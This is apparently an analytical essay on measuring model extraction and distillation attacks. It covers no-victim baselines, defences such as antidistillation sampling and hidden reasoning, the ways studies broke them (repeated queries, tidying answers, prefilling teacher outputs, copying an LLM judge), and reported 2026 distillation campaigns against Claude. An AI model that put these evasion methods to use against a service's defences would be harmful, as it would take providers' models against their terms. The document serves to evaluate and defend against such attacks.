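A definition of theft therefore can't depend on suspicious-looking queries, since an attacker may be able to copy a model without sending any. Choosing queries carefully adds little when the model is easy to learn from random examples, but when it is hard, an attacker can learn things from well-chosen queries that they couldn't get from any practical amount of randomly chosen labelled data.

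The theory covers only part of the no-victim baseline, because the victim labels its random examples. Comparing chosen queries with random ones measures how much it helps to choose the queries, but an experimenter must also compare the victim's labels with true labels to measure how much the victim's labels help.

The results also do not apply directly to commercial image classifiers. They depend on unproved assumptions and concern rules about strings of bits. A monitor for a photograph service, by contrast, could reject images that look like static. Anand and colleagues note that researchers have found few new covert learning algorithms since 2021, perhaps because the definition is so demanding.

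### Scoring the victim's contribution

Suppose an attacker holds half of the CIFAR-10 training photographs without labels, sends them all to a victim with 95.5% task accuracy, and trains a copy that reaches 92%. Shafran and colleagues measured almost exactly these figures. They also found that training on the true labels gave nearly the same accuracy, so this example assumes that baseline reaches 92% too.

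| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Task accuracy |
| Test distribution | CIFAR-10 test photographs |
| Threshold | 90% |
| Budgets | 25,000 photographs, 25,000 queries |
| Prior knowledge | Half of the victim's training photographs |
| Copy | 92% |
| Baseline with true labels | 92% |
| **Victim's contribution** | **0 points** |

The copy passes the threshold and is 3.5 points less accurate than its victim. The attack looks like a success by the usual standards, but the copy would have been at least as accurate if it had been trained on true labels instead of the victim's.

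The attacker did save money. At the prices used earlier, 25,000 queries cost $25 and 25,000 human labels cost $1,000. A $25 budget would buy only 625 human labels for a baseline, but with MixMatch the baseline might lose little accuracy from having fewer labels.

To compare attacks, an experimenter can calculate how much of the distance between the baseline and the victim the copy has closed:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{M(g) - M(g_0)}{M(f) - M(g_0)}$$

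Here $M(f)$ is the victim's score. The result is 0 if querying added nothing and 1 if the copy's score matches the victim's. This measure applies only when the victim scores higher than the baseline, and it becomes unstable when their scores are close.

Earlier experiments provide enough figures to calculate it. For Shi and colleagues, the baseline is their substitute before its first query.

| Attack | Copy | Baseline | Copy's accuracy divided by the victim's | Adjusted score |
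|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch, CIFAR-10, 250 hard or soft answers | 87.98% | 88.92% | 92% | −0.14 |
| Shi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 5,000 hard labels | 81.5% | 80.6% | 87% | 0.07 |
| Shi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 200,000 hard labels | 87.86% | 80.6% | 94% | 0.55 |
| Shi and colleagues, CIFAR-100, 150,000 queries | 60.51% | 45.5% | 76% | 0.44 |

The CIFAR-100 victim contributed 15 points to its copy, more than any other victim in the table, even though that copy has the lowest accuracy relative to its victim's. The MixMatch copy does much better on that ratio, but its adjusted score is about zero once normal variation between runs is taken into account. Even for two fixed models with 92% accuracy, tested on 10,000 photographs, a difference of up to about 0.8 points could be due to chance if their errors were independent.

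### The same scorecard for fidelity

The baseline for fidelity is the agreement between the victim and a model trained on the same photographs with true labels. An experimenter should train several such models, because each will make somewhat different mistakes.

Suppose the copy from the scorecard agrees with the victim on 93% of the test photographs, and an independently trained model agrees with the victim on 92%. The victim always agrees with itself, so $M(f)$ is 100% and the adjusted score is 1/8, or about 0.13. The independent model reached 92% without any queries, so querying the victim added only one percentage point of fidelity.

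The victim's mistakes tell more. These invented counts fit the percentages above:

| Out of 10,000 photographs | Copy | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the true label | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Right where the victim is right | 9,070 | 9,050 |
| Repeats one of the victim's 450 mistakes | 230 | 150 |
| Agrees with the victim | 9,300 | 9,200 |

The copy repeats 51% of the victim's mistakes, while the independent model makes 33% of them. A thief gains nothing from the 80 extra mistakes that the copy shares with the victim, but they are useful for reconnaissance, so the copy can partly succeed at that goal even if it fails at theft.

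The owner can also retrain the victim from new random weights for comparison. If a suspected copy agrees with the original more closely than the retrained versions do, it has probably learned accidents of the original's training, which are hard to get from anywhere else. Recovered weights don't need this comparison, because a model trained without the victim would not have them.

### A copy that gained nothing

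An owner could object that all of this measures the wrong thing. If the attacker at 92% had accepted terms that forbade training a model on the service's answers, they would have done wrong by breaking those terms, whether or not true labels would have worked as well.

The objection is sound, but it concerns permission and harm, not technical success. The owner's loss can also far exceed the attacker's gain. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that stealing a deployed model may destroy its owner's intellectual property even if the thief is a researcher with no commercial purpose. They raise this as an ethical problem with their own recommendation to run tests on real services.

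Whether the victim's answers improved the copy is a separate question from whether its maker was entitled to use them. A company that pays for permission to distil a model may gain a great deal from its answers without wronging anyone, while an attacker with 25,000 suitable photographs may break a contract and gain only cheaper labels. A no-victim baseline can show how much the answers improved the copy, but entitlement depends on the contract and the law.

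## Language models, whose answers are more than labels

Human annotators can replace a classifier because they give the same kind of answer, one class from a fixed list. A language model's answer contains much more. GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, asks how many minutes a day Larry spends on his dog if he walks and plays with it for half an hour twice a day and feeds it for a fifth of an hour. The label is 72, but a language model would typically also write that two half-hours make 60 minutes, that a fifth of an hour is 12 minutes, and that these add up to 72. Its answer also has a tone and a layout. A model trained on many such answers can learn the working, the tone and the layout as well as the label.

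The training step resembles the one for classifiers. A language model writes one token at a time, so for a prompt $x$ and the victim's answer $y$, the attacker minimises

$$-\sum_{t} \log s(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $s$ is the probability that the substitute gives to this token after the prompt and all the earlier tokens. Each token acts as a hard label, but the input that goes with it includes everything the victim has written so far. An attacker who has only the question about Larry doesn't have the sentence about the two half-hours, which is part of the input for "12 minutes". A victim that writes answers is therefore more than a labelling oracle, because it supplies much of the input as well as the labels.

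### The gain over a student without a teacher

Attackers usually want a language model's capability, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and don't need its exact wording. As in other work on distillation, researchers mostly call the victim the teacher and the substitute the student. The natural measure of success is therefore how much more accurate the student is on chosen tasks than a no-victim baseline, the same student trained without the teacher. It is hard to decide what other training the baseline should get. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested students on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder collection of competition problems, and gave figures for two possible baselines.

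| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Question-answer pairs | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning text from frontier models | 51.75–54.78% | 12.09–16.33% |

On GSM8K, students trained on the teachers' text scored about 50 points higher than either untrained students or students trained on question-answer pairs. On MATH, they scored 11 to 15 points higher than untrained students, but only 1 to 5 points higher than those trained on question-answer pairs.

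An untrained student's score is also an unstable baseline. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues report an average of 2.2% for the untrained Llama-3.2-3B in one table and 12.1% in another, on the same three mathematics tests. The prompts probably differed, so part of any gain over an untrained student may come from learning how to respond to the test prompt.

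Some researchers leave out the student's starting score. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine ways a company might alter its model's answers to make them less useful to an attacker. He measured each defence by dividing the score of a student trained on the altered answers by the score of a student trained on the original ones. The ratio was between 0.930 and 1.026 in 26 of 27 comparisons, and Jiang concludes that most of the defences barely work.

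But the student was already a capable model, and Jiang doesn't report its score before distillation. After distillation on the original answers, it scored 67.8% on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems. If it had started at 65%, distillation would have added only 2.8 points, and a defence that removed all of that gain would still have a ratio of 0.96. A ratio close to 1 can therefore mean either that the defence failed or that distillation added little even without the defence.

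### From style to reasoning

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT reproduced its style better than its abilities. Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of imitation data. According to the abstract of the conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, crowd workers rated the copies' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) concludes that imitation improved style, persona and instruction following but fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. The copies therefore succeeded when measured by human ratings but largely failed when measured by gains on hard tasks.

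Gudibande and colleagues concluded from this that a company could protect its advantage by pretraining a strong base model (the model before any training on how to answer). They also concluded that a competitor with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's behaviour without paying for expensive human-written examples.

Later results were better for attackers, at least in mathematics. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and students can train on that working. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with a student made from it by distilling the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

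$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem with a 1% chance of success on one attempt has a 72% chance over 128 attempts, so a high $k$ shows which problems a model can solve at all. The distilled student scored consistently higher than its base model, including at high $k$, so it could solve problems that the base model practically never solved.

This goes beyond copying style, but it is consistent with the emphasis Gudibande and colleagues placed on base models, since this student started with a good deal of mathematics. The choice of examples also matters. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that difficult questions, with long working and varied strategies, were the most effective for distillation.

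To test the value of the working, Jiang gave the student only final answers. The student's score on MATH-500 fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, which he describes as worse than before distillation. Its score on programming problems rose slightly, from 91.5% to 93.9%. Jiang suggests that a program already contains its own reasoning, so a student can learn from the code alone.

The mathematics result may overstate how much the working helps the student. With the same defence in place, the teacher's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working after the teacher has finished shouldn't change its final answer, so the procedure seems to have damaged or lost many of the answers. The student may have done badly partly because it trained on wrong answers.

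### The victim as a grader

A victim can also grade the student's own answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. If the student attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training then raises the likelihood of each right answer with a strength of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and lowers the likelihood of each wrong one with a strength of 0.25.

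A victim that grades the student's answers is a labelling oracle in the strict sense, because it adds only a mark to inputs the attacker already has. Javaheri and colleagues cite an argument that a right-or-wrong score provides on the order of one bit of information per attempt, whereas a written answer provides tens to thousands of bits.

For mathematics and code, the attacker can grade the student's answers without the victim. A program can compare the student's final answer with an answer key, or run its code on a set of tests. These checks serve the same purpose as true labels for photographs, and they may well be more reliable than the victim's grades.

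A checker can't help a student that never succeeds, because if all eight attempts are wrong, every score equals the average and training changes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) explains that this kind of reinforcement learning needs a student with some chance of success from the start, and describes distillation as cheaper and more effective for smaller, weaker models. A written solution gives a weak student something to learn from even when all its attempts fail.

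Javaheri and colleagues compared the two methods. Each student learned from a teacher's written solutions, practised on the same questions with a checker, or did both in that order. The teacher was an open Qwen model that had been through reinforcement learning, with 1.5 billion weights for the smallest student and 14 billion for the others. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests, GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math.

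| Student | Untrained | Teacher only | Checker only | Teacher, then checker | Gain from the teacher over checker only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 0.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% | 6.2 points |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% | 6.8 points |

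Comparing the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen student with the untrained model can overstate the teacher's contribution. The student gained 26.6 points with the teacher, but it gained 30.1 points from practice with a checker and no teacher, and adding the teacher to that practice raised its score by only another half a point. The teacher made a real difference for Llama and Gemma. The Qwen figures need some caution, because Qwen models are known to improve during reinforcement learning even when the rewards are spurious.

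*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that distillation from a teacher on a small number of examples can do better than reinforcement learning with a checker from the same base model. The outcome depends heavily on the quality of the reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues also tested three published models built from one 32-billion-weight base. The student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.4%, while the two models trained with reinforcement learning scored 93.6% and 85.1%.

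In the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy more than distillation did, while distillation improved pass@k more at high $k$. Distillation gives the student some chance of solving problems it could hardly ever solve before, and later reinforcement learning can make that success reliable.

However, the student may be able to generate its own training data to prepare for reinforcement learning. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), one student first trained on self-generated solutions that took varied approaches, and another on 16 solutions per question from QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the first student matched or beat the second in accuracy on the first attempt, and did better over 64 attempts. The first student's training data were also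 more varied. An attacker who has a checker may therefore not need the victim to grade answers or provide solutions.

People can also write worked solutions, and *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) lists human annotators among the sources used in earlier research. Human-written solutions are the closest equivalent of human labels for photographs, but they take far longer to write than a label such as "cat". Javaheri and colleagues did not include them as a baseline.

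### Copying a judge

Many tasks have no answer key. Nobody can look up which of two letters of apology is better, so developers ask people, or another language model, to judge. They can also train a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from examples of people's preferences. If $R(q, a)$ is its score for answer $a$ to question $q$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(R(q, a^+) - R(q, a^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

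where $a^+$ is the preferred answer and $a^-$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 1 means that the model gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of being the better one, and a difference of 3 means 95%.

In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to copy this ability to judge. Their victims included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and their main students had only 1 to 1.7 billion weights. The attack succeeds if the student reproduces the victim's judgments, so the goal is fidelity.

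A judge can score one answer from 1 to 10, choose the better of two, or rank several. The attack asks the victim only for scores and derives comparisons and rankings from them. If three answers score 8, 6 and 6, the first beats both others and the others tie, so three queries also provide three comparisons and a ranking. Sun and colleagues first checked that the victims were consistent enough for this, and found that comparisons derived from scores agreed with the victims' direct comparisons 88.7% of the time on average.

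The paper's best-known figures come from one experiment, in which a Qwen3-1.7B student copied DeepSeek V4 Pro. The plain attack in the table queried the victim on randomly chosen examples.

| Measure | Plain attack | JudgeStealer |
|---|---|---|
| Same score as the victim | 28.0% | 54.0% |
| Within one point of the victim's score | 56.0% | 73.3% |
| Average difference in score | 2.33 points | 1.33 points |
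| Same choice between two answers | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| Same ranking | 70.0% | 71.7% |

Sun and colleagues report 73.3% accuracy for scoring, but this counts scores that are one point off as correct. The student gave exactly the victim's score in 54.0% of cases, and in 36.1% of cases in the equivalent experiment against GPT-5.4.

The attacker's purpose for the judge determines which row matters. An attacker who wants to predict the victim's marks needs exact scores. Reinforcement learning mostly needs the right order, because adding a point to every score leaves each answer's distance from the average unchanged. For that purpose, the student's 87.0% on comparisons is impressive and close to the victims' average consistency with themselves, though the plain attack had already reached 82.9%.

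The main comparison is with other attacks and includes no baseline trained without a victim. A student trained on human preferences would also agree with DeepSeek on many pairs, because one answer is often plainly better than the other.

### A verdict that depends on the attacker

The same defence can look strong or useless depending on who attacks it, so *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by three things, $(Q, D, P)$. The query budget $Q$ is the total number of calls to the victim, and the data budget $D$ is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile $P$ covers what customers can send, what the company does to an answer before returning it, and what customers receive. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the interface determines how much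 an attacker can observe.

Studies of extraction usually give one number for both the prompt budget and the query budget, since each prompt goes to the victim once. The difference matters for language models because good prompts are hard to produce in large numbers, but an attacker can send the same prompt again and get a different answer.

Libon and colleagues tested this on antidistillation sampling, a defence that steers the teacher towards words that should make a student worse. They used 5,231 GSM8K questions and considered only settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems, a loss of up to 20 points. In the original evaluation, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by about 20%.

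| Attacker | How the student did |
|---|---|
| One query per question, trains on the answers as received | Worse than with no distillation at the stronger settings |
| The same queries, but tidies the answers first | Better than with no distillation at every setting |
| At least twice as many queries as questions | Almost as well as without the defence at the three weakest settings |
| Up to four times as many queries, and can write the start of the teacher's answer | Almost as well as without the defence at every setting |

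The tidying takes no extra queries, so even the first attacker could have done it. Some commercial interfaces let users write the start of the teacher's answer as an ordinary feature, though other companies have removed that feature.

To choose a fair query budget, Libon and colleagues look at honest customers. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces customers to ask again, and an attacker can reasonably ask as often as they do. If $r$ is the average number of attempts a customer needs for a right answer, the matched-utility budget is

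$$Q = r \times D$$

With an average of 1.6 attempts per question, for example, the attacker would get about 8,370 queries for the 5,231 questions. A stronger defence raises $r$ and so justifies a larger budget. At the stronger settings tested, this budget was enough for almost complete recovery.

The framework treats everything the attacker does on their own computers as free. This is reasonable for a company that wants to know whether a defence can hold, since the company can't control those computers. The framework is less suitable for judging whether an attack is worthwhile, because training a large student is expensive. Libon and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that the budgets reflect what an attacker could afford compared with the next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch.

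Allouah and colleagues describe the problem as a game:

$$\min_{\text{teacher}}\;\max_{\text{student}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[v(x, y)\right]$$

Here $v(x, y)$ is how useful the answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is for training. The teacher alters its answers to reduce this value, within a limit that keeps them useful to customers. The student then gives more weight to the most useful answers, also within a limit. If the student's limit is zero, it treats all answers equally, as most earlier evaluations assumed. Letting the student reweight the answers raised its accuracy by roughly 50% in relative terms against the strongest defences on GSM8K and MATH. Allouah and colleagues consider this a lower bound on what leaks, since a real attacker could do more than reweight the answers.

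### Training that continues after distillation

All these evaluations test the student as soon as it has finished learning from the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a capable attacker would continue training the student with reinforcement learning, and that evaluations should test the final model. They tested antidistillation sampling at a low strength, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, and at a mild strength, which reduced it by 30%.

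| Teacher | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low defence | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild defence | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

("Before" and "after" refer to reinforcement learning.)

The mild defence seemed to work at first on the Qwen student, whose gain from distillation fell from 13.7 points to 6.4. But after reinforcement learning, the student distilled from the defended teacher scored slightly higher than the one distilled from the undefended teacher. A test right after distillation would therefore have understated how well the attacker could do.

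The top row complicates this conclusion. Without any teacher, the Qwen student reached 40.3%, so the undefended teacher added only 0.3 points to the final score, which left almost no gain for the defence to prevent. The results on Minerva Math alone are better evidence, because there the undefended teacher added 2.5 points and the mildly defended one 2.3.

With the Llama student, the early test made the opposite error and overstated the attacker's success. Under the low defence, the student gained 5 points right after distillation, but after reinforcement learning it was 2 points worse than it would have been without a teacher. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the defended teacher may simply have been a worse teacher, and they doubt that a company would accept a 10% loss of accuracy in its own product.

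Javaheri and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns a defence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use, which is to hide a model's full working and show customers a summary. They trained one Llama student on the full working of the open Qwen teacher, and another on working that a weak helper model had reconstructed from summaries. On the two harder tests, the students averaged about 13% and 10% after distillation. After reinforcement learning, they reached 21.5% and 21.8%, while a student with no teacher reached about 16%. The summaries had therefore preserved the whole gain, though tests run before reinforcement learning would not have shown this.

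When the helper wrote solutions without the summaries, the student ended up no better than with reinforcement learning alone, so the helper was not the source of this gain. The result did not extend to the easier GSM8K, where the student that learned from summaries scored 36.7%, below both the one that learned from full working (48.7%) and the one with no teacher (40.7%). A second round of both kinds of training closed that gap.

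Javaheri and colleagues also used closed models as teachers. After reinforcement learning, the Llama student averaged 28.8% across all three tests with GPT-5 mini's full working and 29.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6's, compared with 24.3% without a teacher. Reconstructed summaries gave similar results.

The open Qwen teacher, however, had brought the same student to 30.5%. An attacker with this student and these questions would have gained nothing by choosing a closed victim over a model that anyone can download. A larger student might learn more from a stronger teacher, but Javaheri and colleagues lacked the resources for reinforcement learning on students with more than 3 billion weights. For language models, the no-victim baseline therefore has to include open teachers as well as checkers and human-written solutions.

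## What reported extraction campaigns show

In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. These accusations are harder to assess than an experiment in which a researcher trains the same student with and without a teacher, because outsiders don't know what went into the finished products. Most of the published figures are query counts, which measure how much data a company collected. A company can collect a lot without improving its model much.

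### What Anthropic counted

In its statement of February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a request and Claude's answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek.

On June 10, Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. According to The Standard, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba in the letter. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures and named seven companies.

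| Company | Exchanges reported in February or June | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
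| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

These numbers can't simply be added up, because the two for Alibaba cover overlapping periods. They also come from Anthropic, the company making the accusations. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank, warns that nobody has independently verified the counts from February and June. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. In Moonshot's case, for example, request details matched the public profiles of senior staff.

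### What the companies asked Claude to do

Most of the campaigns targeted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and long tasks that require software tools. Anthropic says Alibaba trained on Claude's written reasoning to improve Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

Three of the accused companies also used Claude as a grader. In the February statement, Anthropic lists tasks in which DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. According to the September report, Zhipu used Claude to judge its own models' outputs and to score and filter training data, and Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of certain answers. In one campaign, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking problems from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them.

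When Claude only grades, it is a labelling oracle. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges were only for grading, but it says that most of the 3 million exchanges over ten days in June that it attributed to Zhipu were used to clean text Zhipu had already extracted. A large number of exchanges can therefore include many that gave the student nothing new to imitate.

DeepSeek had another aim that neither accuracy nor fidelity would measure. It asked Claude for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, and Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Success would then mean that the new model avoided those topics, whether or not it otherwise resembled Claude.

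Some exchanges may not have been used to train a model. Anthropic found that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Forwarding a request gives the customer exactly the victim's answer, but it does not by itself produce a model that can replace the victim once access is cut off. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service at that time may have been scoring Claude instead.

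### What the accusers say the companies gained

In its February statement, Anthropic claims that the accused companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It also argues that distillation gives competitors these capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. That is the right comparison for an attacker, but Anthropic gives no figure for either cost and no score for a model trained without Claude.

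The September report comes closer to showing a gain. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from distillation in the targeted areas, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It doesn't publish the scores, describe the student or say what other training the student received. The other training matters because a teacher may add very little to a student that also practises with an automatic checker, as Javaheri and colleagues found. Alibaba and Moonshot can also use reinforcement learning, their own earlier models and other teachers, so Anthropic's result may overstate what Claude added to Qwen or Kimi.

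The American government makes its strongest claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The three agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

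The NSA, CISA and FBI infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because a company can run a large, well-organised campaign for data that make up a minor part of its training. The agencies also say that distillation shortened development and lowered costs, and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They may well be right about the omission, but they don't estimate what the data cost or what DeepSeek would have spent without them.

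Some details of the advisory are puzzling. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Both came out in the second half of 2025, months after the original R1, so they could only have influenced later versions. For Moonshot, it lists gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

Other official accounts set different standards. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a White House memo on distillation in April. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports him saying that distillers can't replicate the full capabilities of American models but make similar ones to sell at a lower price. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, reports his warning that such products appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks".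 By this standard, a distiller succeeds with a cheap product that looks good enough to buyers, even if it is much less capable than the victim.

In November, a joint investigation by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that "much of" China's apparent progress in AI rests on extracted capabilities. The investigators received classified briefings, so they may have evidence that the public can't assess.

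Neither Anthropic's statements nor the agencies' case against the individual companies contains a no-victim baseline, and nobody outside the accused companies can easily supply one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, explains that analysts would have to train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. They lack the starting model and both sets of training data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

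Even that experiment would leave two problems. Chinese developers publish many of their models, and CNAS notes that others can freely distill from them. If the run without distilled data used answers from an open Chinese model that had learned from Claude, the baseline would already contain some of what the victim had supplied. The experiment also would not measure help with engineering. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments, which would benefit both versions of the model.

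### How much distillation contributed

CNAS has no direct measurement of distillation's benefit, so it argues from the companies' behaviour. It says well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if they kept distilling without benefit. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. CNAS also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", limited measurements by the research group Epoch AI in which distillation improved models on specific benchmarks, and China's relatively small industry for producing expert training data.

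This is good evidence that the companies expected a benefit. It is weaker evidence of the size of that benefit, because a company will buy data that help only slightly if the price is low enough.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, responded to the February statement with *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which makes 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. CNAS compares this total with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates were used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 on worked examples. It concludes that the extracted tokens would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude" even if the three companies had shared them equally.

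An equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 dataset. The actual shares were very unequal:

| Company | Exchanges in the February statement | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20 to 51 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |

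The comparison is therefore impressive for MiniMax but not for DeepSeek, the company that had made R1.

Lambert thought the exchanges attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve a model, but DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect. He still didn't consider distillation a crucial factor. In the Interconnects article, he pointed out that a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, and that finding out which data help is a research problem in itself. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, which uses most of its computing power on answers the student has to generate itself.

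Later in 2026, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation was becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounted for more of a model's performance. He expected it to help most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Even there, the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. He dismissed the use of Claude as a grader because there were very few samples.

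Lambert's judgement that DeepSeek's use was negligible was reasonable given the February figures. But the September report attributes about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in just two weeks of July, so his judgement can't be extended to models that DeepSeek trained later. The new figures don't show how much those models gained.

The two sides disagree most directly about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reported in July that a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI also said in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for this purpose. Lambert replied to such claims that the timing made it unlikely that Fable had any impact on K3. Both could be right, since a company can collect a lot of data too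 late for it to matter. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, another Anthropic model.

Benchmark scores can't settle the dispute. SCSP estimated the gap between the best American and Chinese models from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. According to the advisory, large campaigns were under way while the gap was growing. The gap might have grown more without distillation, or the campaigns might have achieved little. SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation."

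Chinese models come closer to American models in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but this pattern is just as ambiguous. CNAS observes that one would expect it if distillation transferred technical skills most easily, and also if Chinese companies concentrated on skills they could sell.

Some Chinese models give their name as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's outputs. This can show where some of the data came from, but a model could pick up the name without improving at any task.

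Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, takes a position between the two sides. In her April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies and that it gave them at least some benefit. She thought it unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason for their progress, and said that public information did not show how significant it was. In testimony to a House committee the same month, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited its 2025 finding that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1. That finding is consistent with Toner's view, because it concerns whether DeepSeek used distillation, not how much distillation contributed to R1.

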